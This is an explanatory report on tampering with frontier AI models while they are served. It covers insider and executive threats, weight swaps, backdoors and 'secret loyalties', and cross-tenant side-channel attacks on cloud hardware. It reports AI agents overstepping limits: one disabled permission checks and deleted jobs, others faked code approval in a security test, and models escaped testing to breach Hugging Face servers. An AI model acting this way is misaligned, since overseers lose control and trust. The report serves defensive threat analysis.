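# Tampering with frontier AI models while they are being served: the threat from insiders and cloud co-tenants

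## How frontier models are served and who could alter them

A frontier model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer people's requests. The largest models run on specialised chips in data centres, which often belong to a different company from the one that made the model. Quite a few people and programs have some access to those machines.

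Tampering means changing the weights of a model that is being served, or the software around them, without permission. Users then get answers from a version the maker did not approve. Most discussion of model security concerns theft, in which an attacker copies the weights and runs them elsewhere. Nobody has publicly documented a malicious change to a frontier model's weights during serving, so concern about it rests on expert analysis, laboratory work, accidents and related incidents.

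Information security has long sorted such harms into failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply this scheme to AI in *AI Integrity*. Confidentiality covers the secrecy of weights, user inputs and outputs, and it fails during serving if another customer's program reads a user's prompt from a shared chip's memory. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the model or the systems that train and run it. A model swap, in which an attacker replaces the approved weights with a different set, would violate it. Availability means that the service works. It failed in part on 26 and 27 March 2026, when a network fault between components of the serving system raised error rates for two Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026).

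Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives protect availability, because outages cost money, but that integrity gets too little attention. Their point about incentives seems right, since customers notice an outage within minutes but may never notice a slight change to the model.

This report does not cover two related threats, data poisoning and manipulation through prompts. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful material in the text a model learns from, so the model is already compromised when its maker approves it. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the main route for attacks on integrity, partly because an outsider can poison public web data without any access to the company. In manipulation through prompts, instructions from a user or a web page lead the model to misbehave, but its weights and code remain unchanged.

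### The path of a request

When a user types a question into a chat application, the application puts a system prompt in front of it. This is a block of instructions from the developer, covering things such as tone, length and tools, that the user normally never sees. The combined text goes to the provider's servers, which check the account and, for some models, pass the text through classifiers, smaller models that screen for dangerous requests. A router then picks the machines that will process the request.

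Large services increasingly split that work into two phases. In prefill, the chips process the entire prompt at once. In decode, which follows, they produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the design described in *ELDR* (2026), the router assigns each request a machine for each phase, which determines where the intermediate results travel between phases. Routing also directly affects cost. In *Calibrate, Then Route*, Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested a learned router on a cluster of eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip. With six GPUs, it completed as many requests on time as simple rotation did with seven. Savings like that give engineers a continuing reason to rewrite the routing code, so legitimate changes to it are presumably frequent.

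The decode machine processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it reads the weights from its memory again for every new token. *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026) models this reading as the largest part of decoding time, whatever the batch contains. Because the machine keeps rereading the weights, a change to them in memory would take effect without a restart, and it would reach every user whose requests that machine handled. Users on other machines, which have their own copies, would still get the approved model. The finished text goes back through any output checks to the application, and then to the user.

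### The path of the weights

The weights reach the servers by a separate route. During training, a company saves them at intervals as files called checkpoints. It tests one, approves it for release, stores it, and sends copies to each site that will serve the model. There a loading program reads the files, divides the weights among many chips, often converts them to a more compact number format, and writes them into the chips' memory. One approved checkpoint therefore becomes many copies, some in files and some in working memory. There may also be copies outside this process. Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though Thiergart expected this to become less common.

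Stored weight files are easier to protect than weights in GPU memory. RAND, the American research organisation, lists controls for weights that include encryption in storage and in transit, and regular checks with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes, so a company can compare the file on a server with the one it approved. But once the loading program has split and converted the weights, the copy in GPU memory no longer matches the stored file bit for bit, and a correct hash on that file does not guarantee that the weights the chip is using an hour later are unaltered. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it has loaded, partly addresses this problem.

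### Changes that leave the weights alone

An attacker who wants to change what users receive may not need to touch the weights. The clearest illustration is an accident. In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. As Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, the company traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights:

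- On 4 March it lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before answering.
- On 26 March it shipped a change with a bug that, once a session had been idle for over an hour, threw away the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. The model seemed forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt capping the length of answers. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop from it.

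A hash of the weights would have matched throughout. A malicious person with permission to edit the prompt could have done at least as much damage.

Safeguards also sit outside the main model's weights. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights. Fable 5 went on general release with broader blocking classifiers, while Mythos 5 stayed open only to invited organisations.

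That machinery can fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers blocked nothing in some 133 million exchanges with outside contractors who give feedback on the model. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Nothing suggests malice, and a later review of the surviving transcripts found no worrying misuse. Still, a large group of people used the system for eleven months without a major protection, even though the model's weights had not changed.

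Routing is also a risk because a company may approve several versions of one model for different uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers a variant of Claude Opus 4.6 and a national-security version of Claude, both with reduced refusals. If a router sent ordinary customers to one of these, every file would pass its signature check, but the customers would be using a model nobody had approved for them.

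Changes to a model's weights, prompts or serving code (which here includes routing, settings, caching and classifiers) can look the same to the user, but they differ greatly in how easily an investigator can review them. A prompt is ordinary text, so a reviewer can quickly see that a line is new. Code takes more effort, but programmers have long practice in reviewing it. Altered weights are numbers among billions of others, and nobody can tell what the new ones do by reading them.

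### Who shares the machine

Cloud providers rent out chips in several ways, and the differences decide whether a stranger's program can get anywhere near a model.

A customer can rent a whole machine. The provider still controls the building, the network and the management software, but no other customer's programs run on the machine. A smaller customer can rent part of a GPU. Some NVIDIA chips can be divided in hardware into as many as seven parts, each with its own share of memory and processing units. Several customers can also take turns running programs on the same GPU, kept apart largely by software. In both cases, the customers are co-tenants on one chip. Customers can also be co-tenants on a server where each has separate AI chips but all share the main processor and memory.

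Frontier models are so large that a company serving one fills whole servers and has no reason to rent part of a chip. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published weights, has 671 billion parameters (another word for weights), and *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) uses it as a representative workload for large clusters. The model uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token, but the chips need to hold them all. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. That requires at least nine GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size, before counting any space for users' conversations. Anthropic describes its own weights as "multi-terabyte".

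This is an inference from size, and it does not rule out other kinds of sharing, such as common networks and storage. But it means the results of an experiment in which one program attacks another on the same small GPU cannot simply be assumed to apply to a frontier model. They apply much more directly to small models and to customers who rent part of a GPU.

The fourth arrangement is partner hosting, where a cloud company runs the model and sells access to it. Anthropic offers its main Claude models directly and also through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, keeps a separate deployment account for each model maker on its Bedrock service, and the makers cannot access those accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. A rogue engineer at the AI company therefore has no direct route to tamper with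 the running copy, but the company also cannot inspect that copy for tampering.

Anthropic also trains and serves Claude on an unusually wide range of hardware: Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Amazon says that one cluster, Project Rainier, has nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic said in an earlier announcement that it spans several American data centres. The number of hosts is still growing, and The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* names SpaceX and Google among Anthropic's suppliers. SpaceX merged in February 2026 with xAI, which develops a rival model. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes xAI renting large amounts of capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A competitor's staff may therefore maintain some of the machines Claude runs on. This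 isn't evidence of misconduct, but it adds to the people Anthropic has to trust.

### Who has access

A co-tenant has the least access. It can run its own programs on hardware it shares with the target but has no account on the target's systems. To do harm, it must be on the right machine and exploit a flaw in whatever separates the customers.

The cloud provider's staff have much more direct access to the servers. Technicians can physically reach them, and some administrators control the software that starts, stops and updates them. Few if any of these people have permission to open a customer's weights, but for tampering, what they are technically able to do matters more than what they are permitted to do.

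Engineers at the AI company need access to approve checkpoints and to write and fix the serving code. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. It states that its current security standard is not meant to withstand "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Read literally, that definition covers many of the people who keep the service running, possibly including some at the cloud providers. The August report again left these insiders out of scope, and Anthropic's view there was that no frontier developer yet meets the higher standard of protecting against them.

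Executives may have less technical skill but more authority. Banerjee and Aarne write that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. A two-person rule is weak protection against someone who can tell the second person what to do. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders in general as moderately likely to attempt an attack on integrity, and states as the most likely. They note that the groups overlap because intelligence services recruit employees.

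An outsider can also gain an insider's access by stealing a password or access token. Anthropic's defences against this include hourly logins for privileged accounts, hardware security keys and a block on requests from unapproved networks. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they took no weights. Stealing credentials for the system that deploys the model would be far more serious than stealing a key like this, which only lets its holder send requests.

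The newest insiders are AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. By February 2026 Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6 across research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, sometimes with no human operator. For more than 90% of employees, an automated supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case that such monitoring missed. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to launch more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

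Nobody altered a model in that episode. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably lack the intelligence and agency to attack a model's integrity on purpose. That judgment now looks too optimistic, at least about ability. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, giving the models internet access and removing the usual safeguards. In ten runs, the models took unsanctioned action against real targets. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for it. Review by a second party is also one of the main controls on changes to serving code.

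## Expert threat analyses: how altering a model differs from stealing it

In 2024, RAND studied what it would take to keep a range of malicious actors from stealing model weights. Banerjee and Aarne wrote *AI Integrity* because they knew of no equivalent framework covering attackers who want to alter a model rather than steal it.

### Sabotage and subversion

Some expert threat analyses divide attacks that alter a model by what the attacker wants. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more expensive to run. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker's aims.

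Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is fairly easy to catch, because a company that tests its models regularly will see their scores fall. They also think it is unlikely for now, because states have mostly sabotaged weapons programmes and critical infrastructure, and AI is not yet central to either. In an earlier post, Banerjee was more cautious about detection. He noted that an attack could make a model worse at real work without lowering its benchmark scores, and that a company might see a fall in performance but not find the cause. The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 support this more cautious view. Nobody was trying to hide the three changes that caused them, but Anthropic did not finish tracing those changes until at least six weeks after it made the first.

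Subversion comes in three grades. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party on every topic. Because the bias appears everywhere, evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking political questions. A basic backdoor, which researchers can already build, is harder to find. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a phrase or a sign that it is working on government software, and then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code.

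The most serious is what Banerjee and Aarne call a sophisticated secret loyalty. The model uses its own judgement to advance someone's interests across many situations, needs no trigger, and hides what it is doing. They thought current models lacked the ability to scheme in this way but might soon acquire it. They add that the same attack may produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending mainly on how capable the model is. If so, the same tampering becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, even if attackers don't become more skilled.

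*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, treats the problem as nearer. It says that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that these loyalties evade black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers.

### Which attacks rank highest

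Banerjee and Aarne put data poisoning first. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An outsider who plants text on the web has little control over whether it survives filtering or has the intended effect. Poisoning the smaller, mostly private datasets used later in training usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first.

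They give a lower priority to direct edits of the weights because they consider these edits easy to detect. Their examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, are crude. The zeros are easy to see. Noise makes the model's error rate jump, and developers record that rate for every checkpoint they save.

They treat model swaps as a separate worry. Banerjee points out that a swap bypasses every defence that works by protecting training data. A footnote in *AI Integrity* extends the concern to system prompts, since a malicious prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne also consider it quite plausible that someone would plant bugs in a company's training systems to slow its work, though they leave this out of their analysis.

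Data poisoning, which tops this ranking, does not apply to tampering during serving, which leaves direct edits and swaps. The reassurance about direct edits is limited because it relies on error rates that developers log during training, and they may not measure the error rate of the copy in a GPU's memory months later. It also covers only clumsy edits, and an attacker who can reach the weights may choose something less obvious than noise. Banerjee concedes part of this, saying that fast-moving developers may well skip the checks that would reveal tampering.

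Banerjee and Aarne state that attacks on integrity are already happening, but their example does not concern serving. They cite "Pliny the Liberator", a security researcher who in 2025 placed text in public code repositories on which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was later trained, giving users a way round its safeguards. In an earlier post, Banerjee names a different model, xAI's Grok 4, describes the poisoning as inadvertent, and says there is no evidence that Pliny secretly poisoned public repositories. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both the harm was done before the model was released.

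### Which attackers are likeliest

Banerjee and Aarne rank states first because of their money, their motives and their record of attacking industrial systems. The risk of exposure restrains states, and they may not want to use up their limited stock of undisclosed software flaws on a minor target.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attack. The prospect of prison deters some of them, though the law is partly unsettled. American espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether the main computer-crime statute covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company granted.

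Terrorist groups are also rated moderately likely to try, but with a lower chance of success. Banerjee and Aarne expect them to stick to crude poisoning of public data, which makes them a minor concern for models being served. Ordinary criminals are not on the list, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort.

Misaligned AI agents, meaning systems with goals their makers did not intend, are on the list but have no likelihood rating. That gap has become more conspicuous since 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models had broken out of a testing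 environment. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that they eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. The incident shows that AI agents can now break into the kind of company that stores and distributes models, but not whether one would ever want to alter a model.

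### Theft and tampering compared

Both kinds of attacker are after the same object, but they need different things from it.

| | Theft | Tampering during serving |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to read any complete copy | Ability to change a copy in use, or the software around it |
| Data moved | The whole model, outwards | Possibly nothing outwards; a swap brings a model in |
| Duration | Over once the copy is out | Works only while the change stays in place |
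| Who is harmed | The company, and victims of later misuse | Users, and people who rely on their work |
| What might give it away | A large or unusual outflow | Odd behaviour, or a failed integrity check |
| Recovery | Nobody can recall the copy | A clean copy can go back in, but earlier outputs remain |
| If the weights are public | Little left to steal | The motive survives |

Getting the necessary access is easier for a thief, who can take any complete copy of the model, including an old backup or one on a researcher's laptop. Someone who wants to change what users receive has to reach a copy that serves them, or something upstream of it. But the people who deploy models need that kind of access to do their jobs. In his essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who worked on the RAND study, recommends hardening every interface to the weights against both copying and "unilateral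 modification", including by insiders.

Defenders have an advantage against tampering, at least in principle, because it has to last. A thief needs to succeed only once, whereas a tampered copy has to keep running, and the company's next release will normally replace it.

Theft and tampering also harm different people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a stolen model to an openly released one with fewer restraints, because a thief could strip the safeguards from the most capable models and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that keep companies careful. The company also loses exclusive use of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If the model is tampered with instead, the company may lose nothing for a long time. Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants backdoors for use in wartime, which do not affect the company's peacetime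 profits. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore spend more on preventing theft than on preventing tampering.

An openly released model can still be tampered with, even though there is no point in stealing it. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, but its users still need to receive the real one. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists several people who could pass them an altered copy, including a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over a publishing account, and someone who intercepts the download. A business that hosts an open model for customers has the same problem on its own servers, with the advantage that anybody can compare its stored file with the public original.

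The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so theft does not have a longer record of incidents than tampering. For frontier models, assessments of both threats rest on judgements about what attackers could do and would want.

### A terabyte over a slow link

The difference in data moved has a large practical effect. If a model's weights occupy one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the only link out of the servers carries one megabit (a million bits) per second, copying the weights out would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

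Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea of upload limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Weights are far larger than a chatbot's answers, so a company could in principle limit outgoing data so tightly that even an attacker in full control of the servers could not get the weights out soon enough to be useful. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, calls for hardware to enforce such a limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attempted theft.

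A busy public service would need more than one megabit per second. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out a terabyte of text a day, about the size of a frontier model. A link carrying that text would need to run at around 93 megabits per second, and a thief who filled it could take the model in a day. Compressing the answers before they leave allows a lower cap. With the methods tested there, the theft would take about ten days, or about twenty if the model first rewrote its answers as briefly as possible. A reader of the post objected that the thief would have to crowd out every paying customer for the whole day, which somebody would surely notice. That seems right, so the link's spare capacity matters more than its total capacity. Anthropic already uses bandwidth limits of this kind.

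These numbers don't matter for tampering, because a person who changes the weights, the prompt or the routing from inside sends nothing out. An outbound cap of one bit per second would not slow them down. Swapping the model does require moving a terabyte in, but a company that releases new models every few months needs a fast way to bring in weights.

Other precautions help against both theft and tampering. In its list of controls, RAND recommends keeping weights on secure, isolated servers to reduce both. Thiergart and colleagues propose letting only approved, signed code run next to the weights and requiring two people to authorise critical operations. They also note that the right building specifications depend on whether a company fears only the theft of weights and keys or sabotage as well. A company that is well protected against theft can therefore still have much to do against tampering.

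### Restoring a clean copy

A company that discovers its model has been altered can restore the weights by reloading the approved checkpoint, whereas it can't get a stolen copy back. This is one reason to worry less about tampering than theft, but reloading doesn't fix anything the altered model produced in the meantime.

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional case that illustrates this. In late 2028, AI writes roughly 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence has subverted a popular coding agent so that it adds subtle security flaws to American software. The agent's maker finds out nine months later. The company could presumably withdraw the agent within hours, but by then nobody can tell safe code from unsafe, and government and industry have to rewrite years of infrastructure. The attackers in the story poison training data, but the clean-up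 would be much the same if they had swapped the weights on the servers.

Banerjee has doubts about the scenario because testing before release would probably have caught a backdoor that reacts to all American code. This objection is much weaker if the model was swapped during serving, since the tests would have examined the approved model and found nothing wrong. A better objection is that the scenario requires a change that is both widespread and unnoticed for nine months, which is probably the hardest combination to achieve. Millions of users could notice a change with wide effects, while a change confined to rare circumstances may last much longer but leaves less to clean up.

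Even a shorter episode could cause damage that a company cannot repair by reloading a clean copy of the model. The company can at least search for the code an agent wrote in a given week, but decisions influenced by the model are harder to trace. An official who read a slanted briefing in March may have acted on it in April, and others will have acted on that official's decision.

Tampering can also spread through training data, because companies increasingly train new models on text that their existing models write. Banerjee describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers prompted one model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. This happened only when both models came from the same base model, but that condition is easy to meet inside a single company. If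 a model stayed altered for a month, it could pass a trait to its successor through data that looks harmless, and restoring the original model's weights would not remove the trait from the successor.

How much a company has to clean up depends on how precisely it can date the change. A company that verifies its running models every day has to distrust one day's output, while one that last checked in January and finds the problem in September has to distrust everything since January. The argument from reversibility is therefore fairly strong for sabotage of an ordinary chatbot that someone checks often, but weak for a subverted coding agent or a model that helps to train the next one.

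### The advantages defenders have

Banerjee (2026), one of the same experts, is more hopeful in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, and argues that defenders have five structural advantages against secret loyalties compared with misaligned AI, where nobody intended the bad behaviour. The argument doesn't compare tampering with theft, so it doesn't support the idea that tampering is the lesser danger. Some of the advantages also apply better than others to tampering during serving.

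Few people are plausible beneficiaries of a secret loyalty. Banerjee counts perhaps 25 high-priority candidates among senior officials and AI executives, and between 500 and 2,000 people if one includes every technical insider with access to training systems. An auditor can test a model for loyalty to each of them by name. Catching the culprit once may also be enough, since the company can dismiss that person and prosecutors can bring charges, though Banerjee admits that this works less well against a state. Both points apply whether the model was altered on a server or in training.

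A single attacker is also unlikely to get into every leading company. Customers could therefore have Claude, Gemini and GPT check each other's work, and a model with a hidden loyalty should stand out. Copies of the same model served on different clouds should also behave alike, so comparing them could reveal tampering. But Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no comparable model to check its work.

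Banerjee also suggests that defenders might reproduce the attacker's method on a model of their own and learn what traces it leaves. Banerjee presents this only as a possibility, with no particular reason to expect it.

The defender's advantage from monitoring chat logs carries over least well to attacks on a model being served. Banerjee expects that planting a loyalty will be too difficult for one researcher, so the attacker will get an AI system to do the technical work. The attacker would then have to type instructions in ordinary language, and the company could watch for them. That is plausible for an attack during training, but an engineer who misuses permission to deploy models might never type anything incriminating to an AI.

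The ICML paper takes a similar position to Banerjee's, describing the specific beneficiary as a foothold for defence. However, Banerjee is not confident that companies have the monitoring, logging and security to use these advantages.

### Why executives are a separate problem

Executives are harder to guard against than other insiders because they have the authority to override controls, and Banerjee ranks them with states as the top concerns. They can also access training systems and versions of the model that refuse no requests, and their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over. Junior engineers lack the authority to override controls, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that they have more direct contact with the weights and attract less notice than senior staff.

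Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to be greatest after a sudden leap in capability, when one company has a far more powerful model than anyone else. A chief executive could then use a loyal model to shape public debate or government policy. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest match, because its diesel cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road, much as a backdoored model behaves well under evaluation.

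The most extreme outcome Banerjee fears is a coup. People who try to seize power have generally needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. The more of that work AI systems do, the fewer people are left to refuse, and a model with a hidden loyalty would not refuse its principal (the person it secretly serves). Banerjee names three abilities, any one of which might make catastrophe possible: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion (which Banerjee describes as fairly speculative) and control of robots. Automated research is expected soonest, and a secretly loyal model that trains its own successors could pass its loyalty on to them without further help.

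Defining tampering as an unauthorised change is also difficult when the suspect is an executive, who may be the person who authorises changes. The altered model would then carry a valid signature and pass every check against the approved files. Banerjee and Aarne observe that human organisations already blur the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. The most workable test is probably the one in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which is based on disclosure. Customers, journalists and regulators can object to a rule that a model should favour someone only if they know about it. By this test, an executive's secret change counts as tampering even if it was formally authorised.

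An executive may get some of the benefit of tampering without changing the model. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models on identical facts about a possible investment, varying only two sentences in the system prompt that said whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board of directors or an external auditor. The results suggest that unaltered models act to further the chief executive's private incentives when told they work for that person. This complicates Banerjee's proposal to test models for loyalty to named people, because the tests would have to distinguish planted loyalty from the deference that ordinary models already show to whoever seems to be in charge.

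### What expert judgement cannot settle

Ratings such as "moderately likely" are hard to use because Banerjee and Aarne attach no probabilities or time period to them. A reader cannot tell whether an insider attack has a 5% or a 50% chance of happening this decade, and no later event could prove the ratings wrong. Banerjee and Aarne's reasons are more useful because readers can check them without relying on the experts' sense of probability. One example is the argument that limiting how much data can leave a system does not prevent changes made to the model inside it.

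The experts also disagree about how hard it is to plant a loyalty, which only experiments can settle. Banerjee expects it to be technically demanding. Another post, *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, likewise supposes that a general loyalty is harder to instil than a simple backdoor. A commenter on that post strongly disagreed, arguing that a capable model already knows who the beneficiary is and roughly what they want.

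The lack of known cases is also weak evidence about whether tampering has happened. Banerjee observes that nobody hears about successful sabotage, because victims keep quiet and attackers have no reason to boast. This is fair, but it would be just as true if nobody had ever tried to alter a frontier model. Governments may know more, because they hold classified intelligence on threats that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developers cannot access. Outside analysts presumably lack it too.

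Forecasts about human insiders should also be modest. Organisations have studied disloyal employees for decades and have real cases to learn from, yet *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) still describes the risks as hard to understand and manage. AI companies have fewer cases and less experience. The threat from co-tenants is easier to investigate, because researchers can rent a share of a chip and test what one customer's program can learn about another's.

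## Demonstrations that cloud tenants can read each other's data

Since 2009, researchers have tested whether cloud tenants can read each other's data, mostly on the main processors (CPUs) of cloud servers. A frontier model's weights sit mainly in GPU memory while it runs, so the results apply only indirectly. They are still good evidence of how well cloud providers isolate customers from one another, because some tests took place on live commercial services and the providers responded publicly.

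### Why shared hardware leaks

A cloud provider usually divides a server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor gives each virtual machine its share of the processor and memory, and stops it from reading the others' memory directly. But the virtual machines still share physical parts, including the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds recently used data.

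The cache is small, so when one customer's program loads data, it pushes out data that another customer's program left there. The second program then has to fetch its data again from the slower main memory. By timing these fetches, it can detect that the first program has been active, and very fine measurements can sometimes reveal what that program was doing. Information leaks this way even though the hypervisor blocks every direct attempt to read another customer's memory.

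AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives a simpler example of a timing leak. A program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first wrong character. A guess that begins correctly takes slightly longer to fail, so someone who times the replies can work out the password character by character.

Modern processors have another class of flaws, called transient execution vulnerabilities, which became public in 2018. To save time, processors run some instructions before confirming that the program needs them or is allowed to run them. If the instructions turn out to be unneeded or forbidden, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched may still be in the cache, where an attacker can use timing to recover it. These flaws are more serious than the older cache leaks because they can expose the contents of memory, not just patterns of activity.

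### Finding a neighbour in Amazon's cloud

Sharing a server with strangers is riskier if an attacker can choose its neighbours. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, tested whether this was possible on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. Using only what any paying customer could do, they found that in some realistic situations spending a few dollars gave them a 40% chance of landing on the same physical server as a chosen target.

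The researchers also tried to get a virtual machine onto the same server as a demonstration system from the software company rPath. They succeeded once, using 40 virtual machines, but another time they failed after several rounds of attempts. They thought the target's server was already full. A company that fills whole servers with its frontier models likewise leaves no room for another tenant.

The leaked information was modest. On EC2, the researchers could tell when a neighbouring virtual machine was busy and roughly distinguish a website receiving 50 requests a minute from one receiving 200. In their laboratory, on an otherwise idle machine, they also detected when a user of a neighbouring virtual machine pressed a key, missing about 5% of keystrokes. Keystroke timings can help an attacker recover a typed password. The researchers did not extract any cryptographic keys, though they saw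 no fundamental obstacle to doing so.

Amazon replied in a security bulletin, *MIT and UC San Diego researchers publish report* (2009). It said it was introducing safeguards against the methods for locating a target, but it called the side-channel attacks hypothetical and said they came from a laboratory setup that did not match EC2. That criticism was fair for the keystroke attack but wrong for the measurements of load and web traffic, which the researchers had made on EC2.

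Ristenpart and colleagues recommended that providers let customers pay for a physical machine of their own. Blocking side channels one by one would work only if defenders had thought of all of them, which the researchers considered difficult. A customer who pays for a private machine still has to trust that it is private. In *HomeAlone*, Zhang, Juels and colleagues proposed using a side channel defensively, to let such a customer detect whether anyone else was on the machine.

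### A private key crosses the boundary

*Cross-VM Side Channels and Their Use to Extract Private Keys* (Zhang, Juels and colleagues, 2012) was the first paper to show that one virtual machine could steal something as detailed as a cryptographic key from another on a modern multi-core server. The laboratory demonstration used two virtual machines that ran on Xen, the hypervisor that EC2 also used, and at times took turns on the same processor core.

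The victim ran GnuPG, a popular encryption program, and the attacker observed traces of its activity in the core's cache. Within a few hours, the attacker had narrowed the victim's private key to fewer than 10,000 possibilities, which a computer can try quickly.

The experiment relied on an attacker who was already on the same server as the victim and had a copy of the victim's software. It also relied on that software running different code depending on the secret key. Programmers can avoid this last weakness. AWS, for instance, uses an encryption library whose timing barely depends on the secrets it handles. But better encryption software doesn't protect against flaws that expose memory directly.

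### Meltdown, Spectre and L1TF

The first widely known flaws of that kind, Meltdown and Spectre, became public in January 2018. Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory that belonged to the operating system. A Spectre attacker influences the processor's predictions while it runs someone else's program, causing that program to expose its own secrets.

A third flaw, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), was at least as worrying for clouds. It affected several generations of Intel processors and let a virtual machine read data from the L1 cache, a small cache private to each core, even if the data came from another customer or the hypervisor.

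Providers responded quickly. AWS was among a small group of companies that worked on Meltdown and Spectre before their disclosure, and it says it had dealt with all the risks in its infrastructure by then. When L1TF became public in August 2018, AWS announced in *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) that it had updated every EC2 host.

Intel fixed L1TF in later processors, but data centres keep servers for years, and the older ones had to rely on software protections. Cloud providers cleared the L1 cache at certain moments and stopped different customers from using the same core at once. These measures blocked the known attack between customers without removing the flaw. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, explains that a complete software fix would have slowed the machines so much that providers chose options that slowed them less. A customer could still in principle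 read some of the hypervisor's data, but Linux developers doubted anyone could do this in practice.

### An old flaw on a current cloud

In 2025 Hertogh and colleagues proved those doubts wrong. They combined L1TF with a common Spectre-related code fragment that developers had considered nearly harmless by itself. They rented virtual machines from Google and Amazon through ordinary accounts and had no inside information about either company's systems.

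On Google Cloud's N1 machines, the researchers read the private key of a web server running in another virtual machine. The attack succeeded in 25 of 28 runs and took 14.2 hours on average, though one early stage could take anywhere from half an hour to three days, depending on luck. To test whether noise from other customers would make the attack impractical, as had been assumed, they also loaded the server with heavy disk, network and memory activity. All ten runs under those conditions succeeded, in about the same time.

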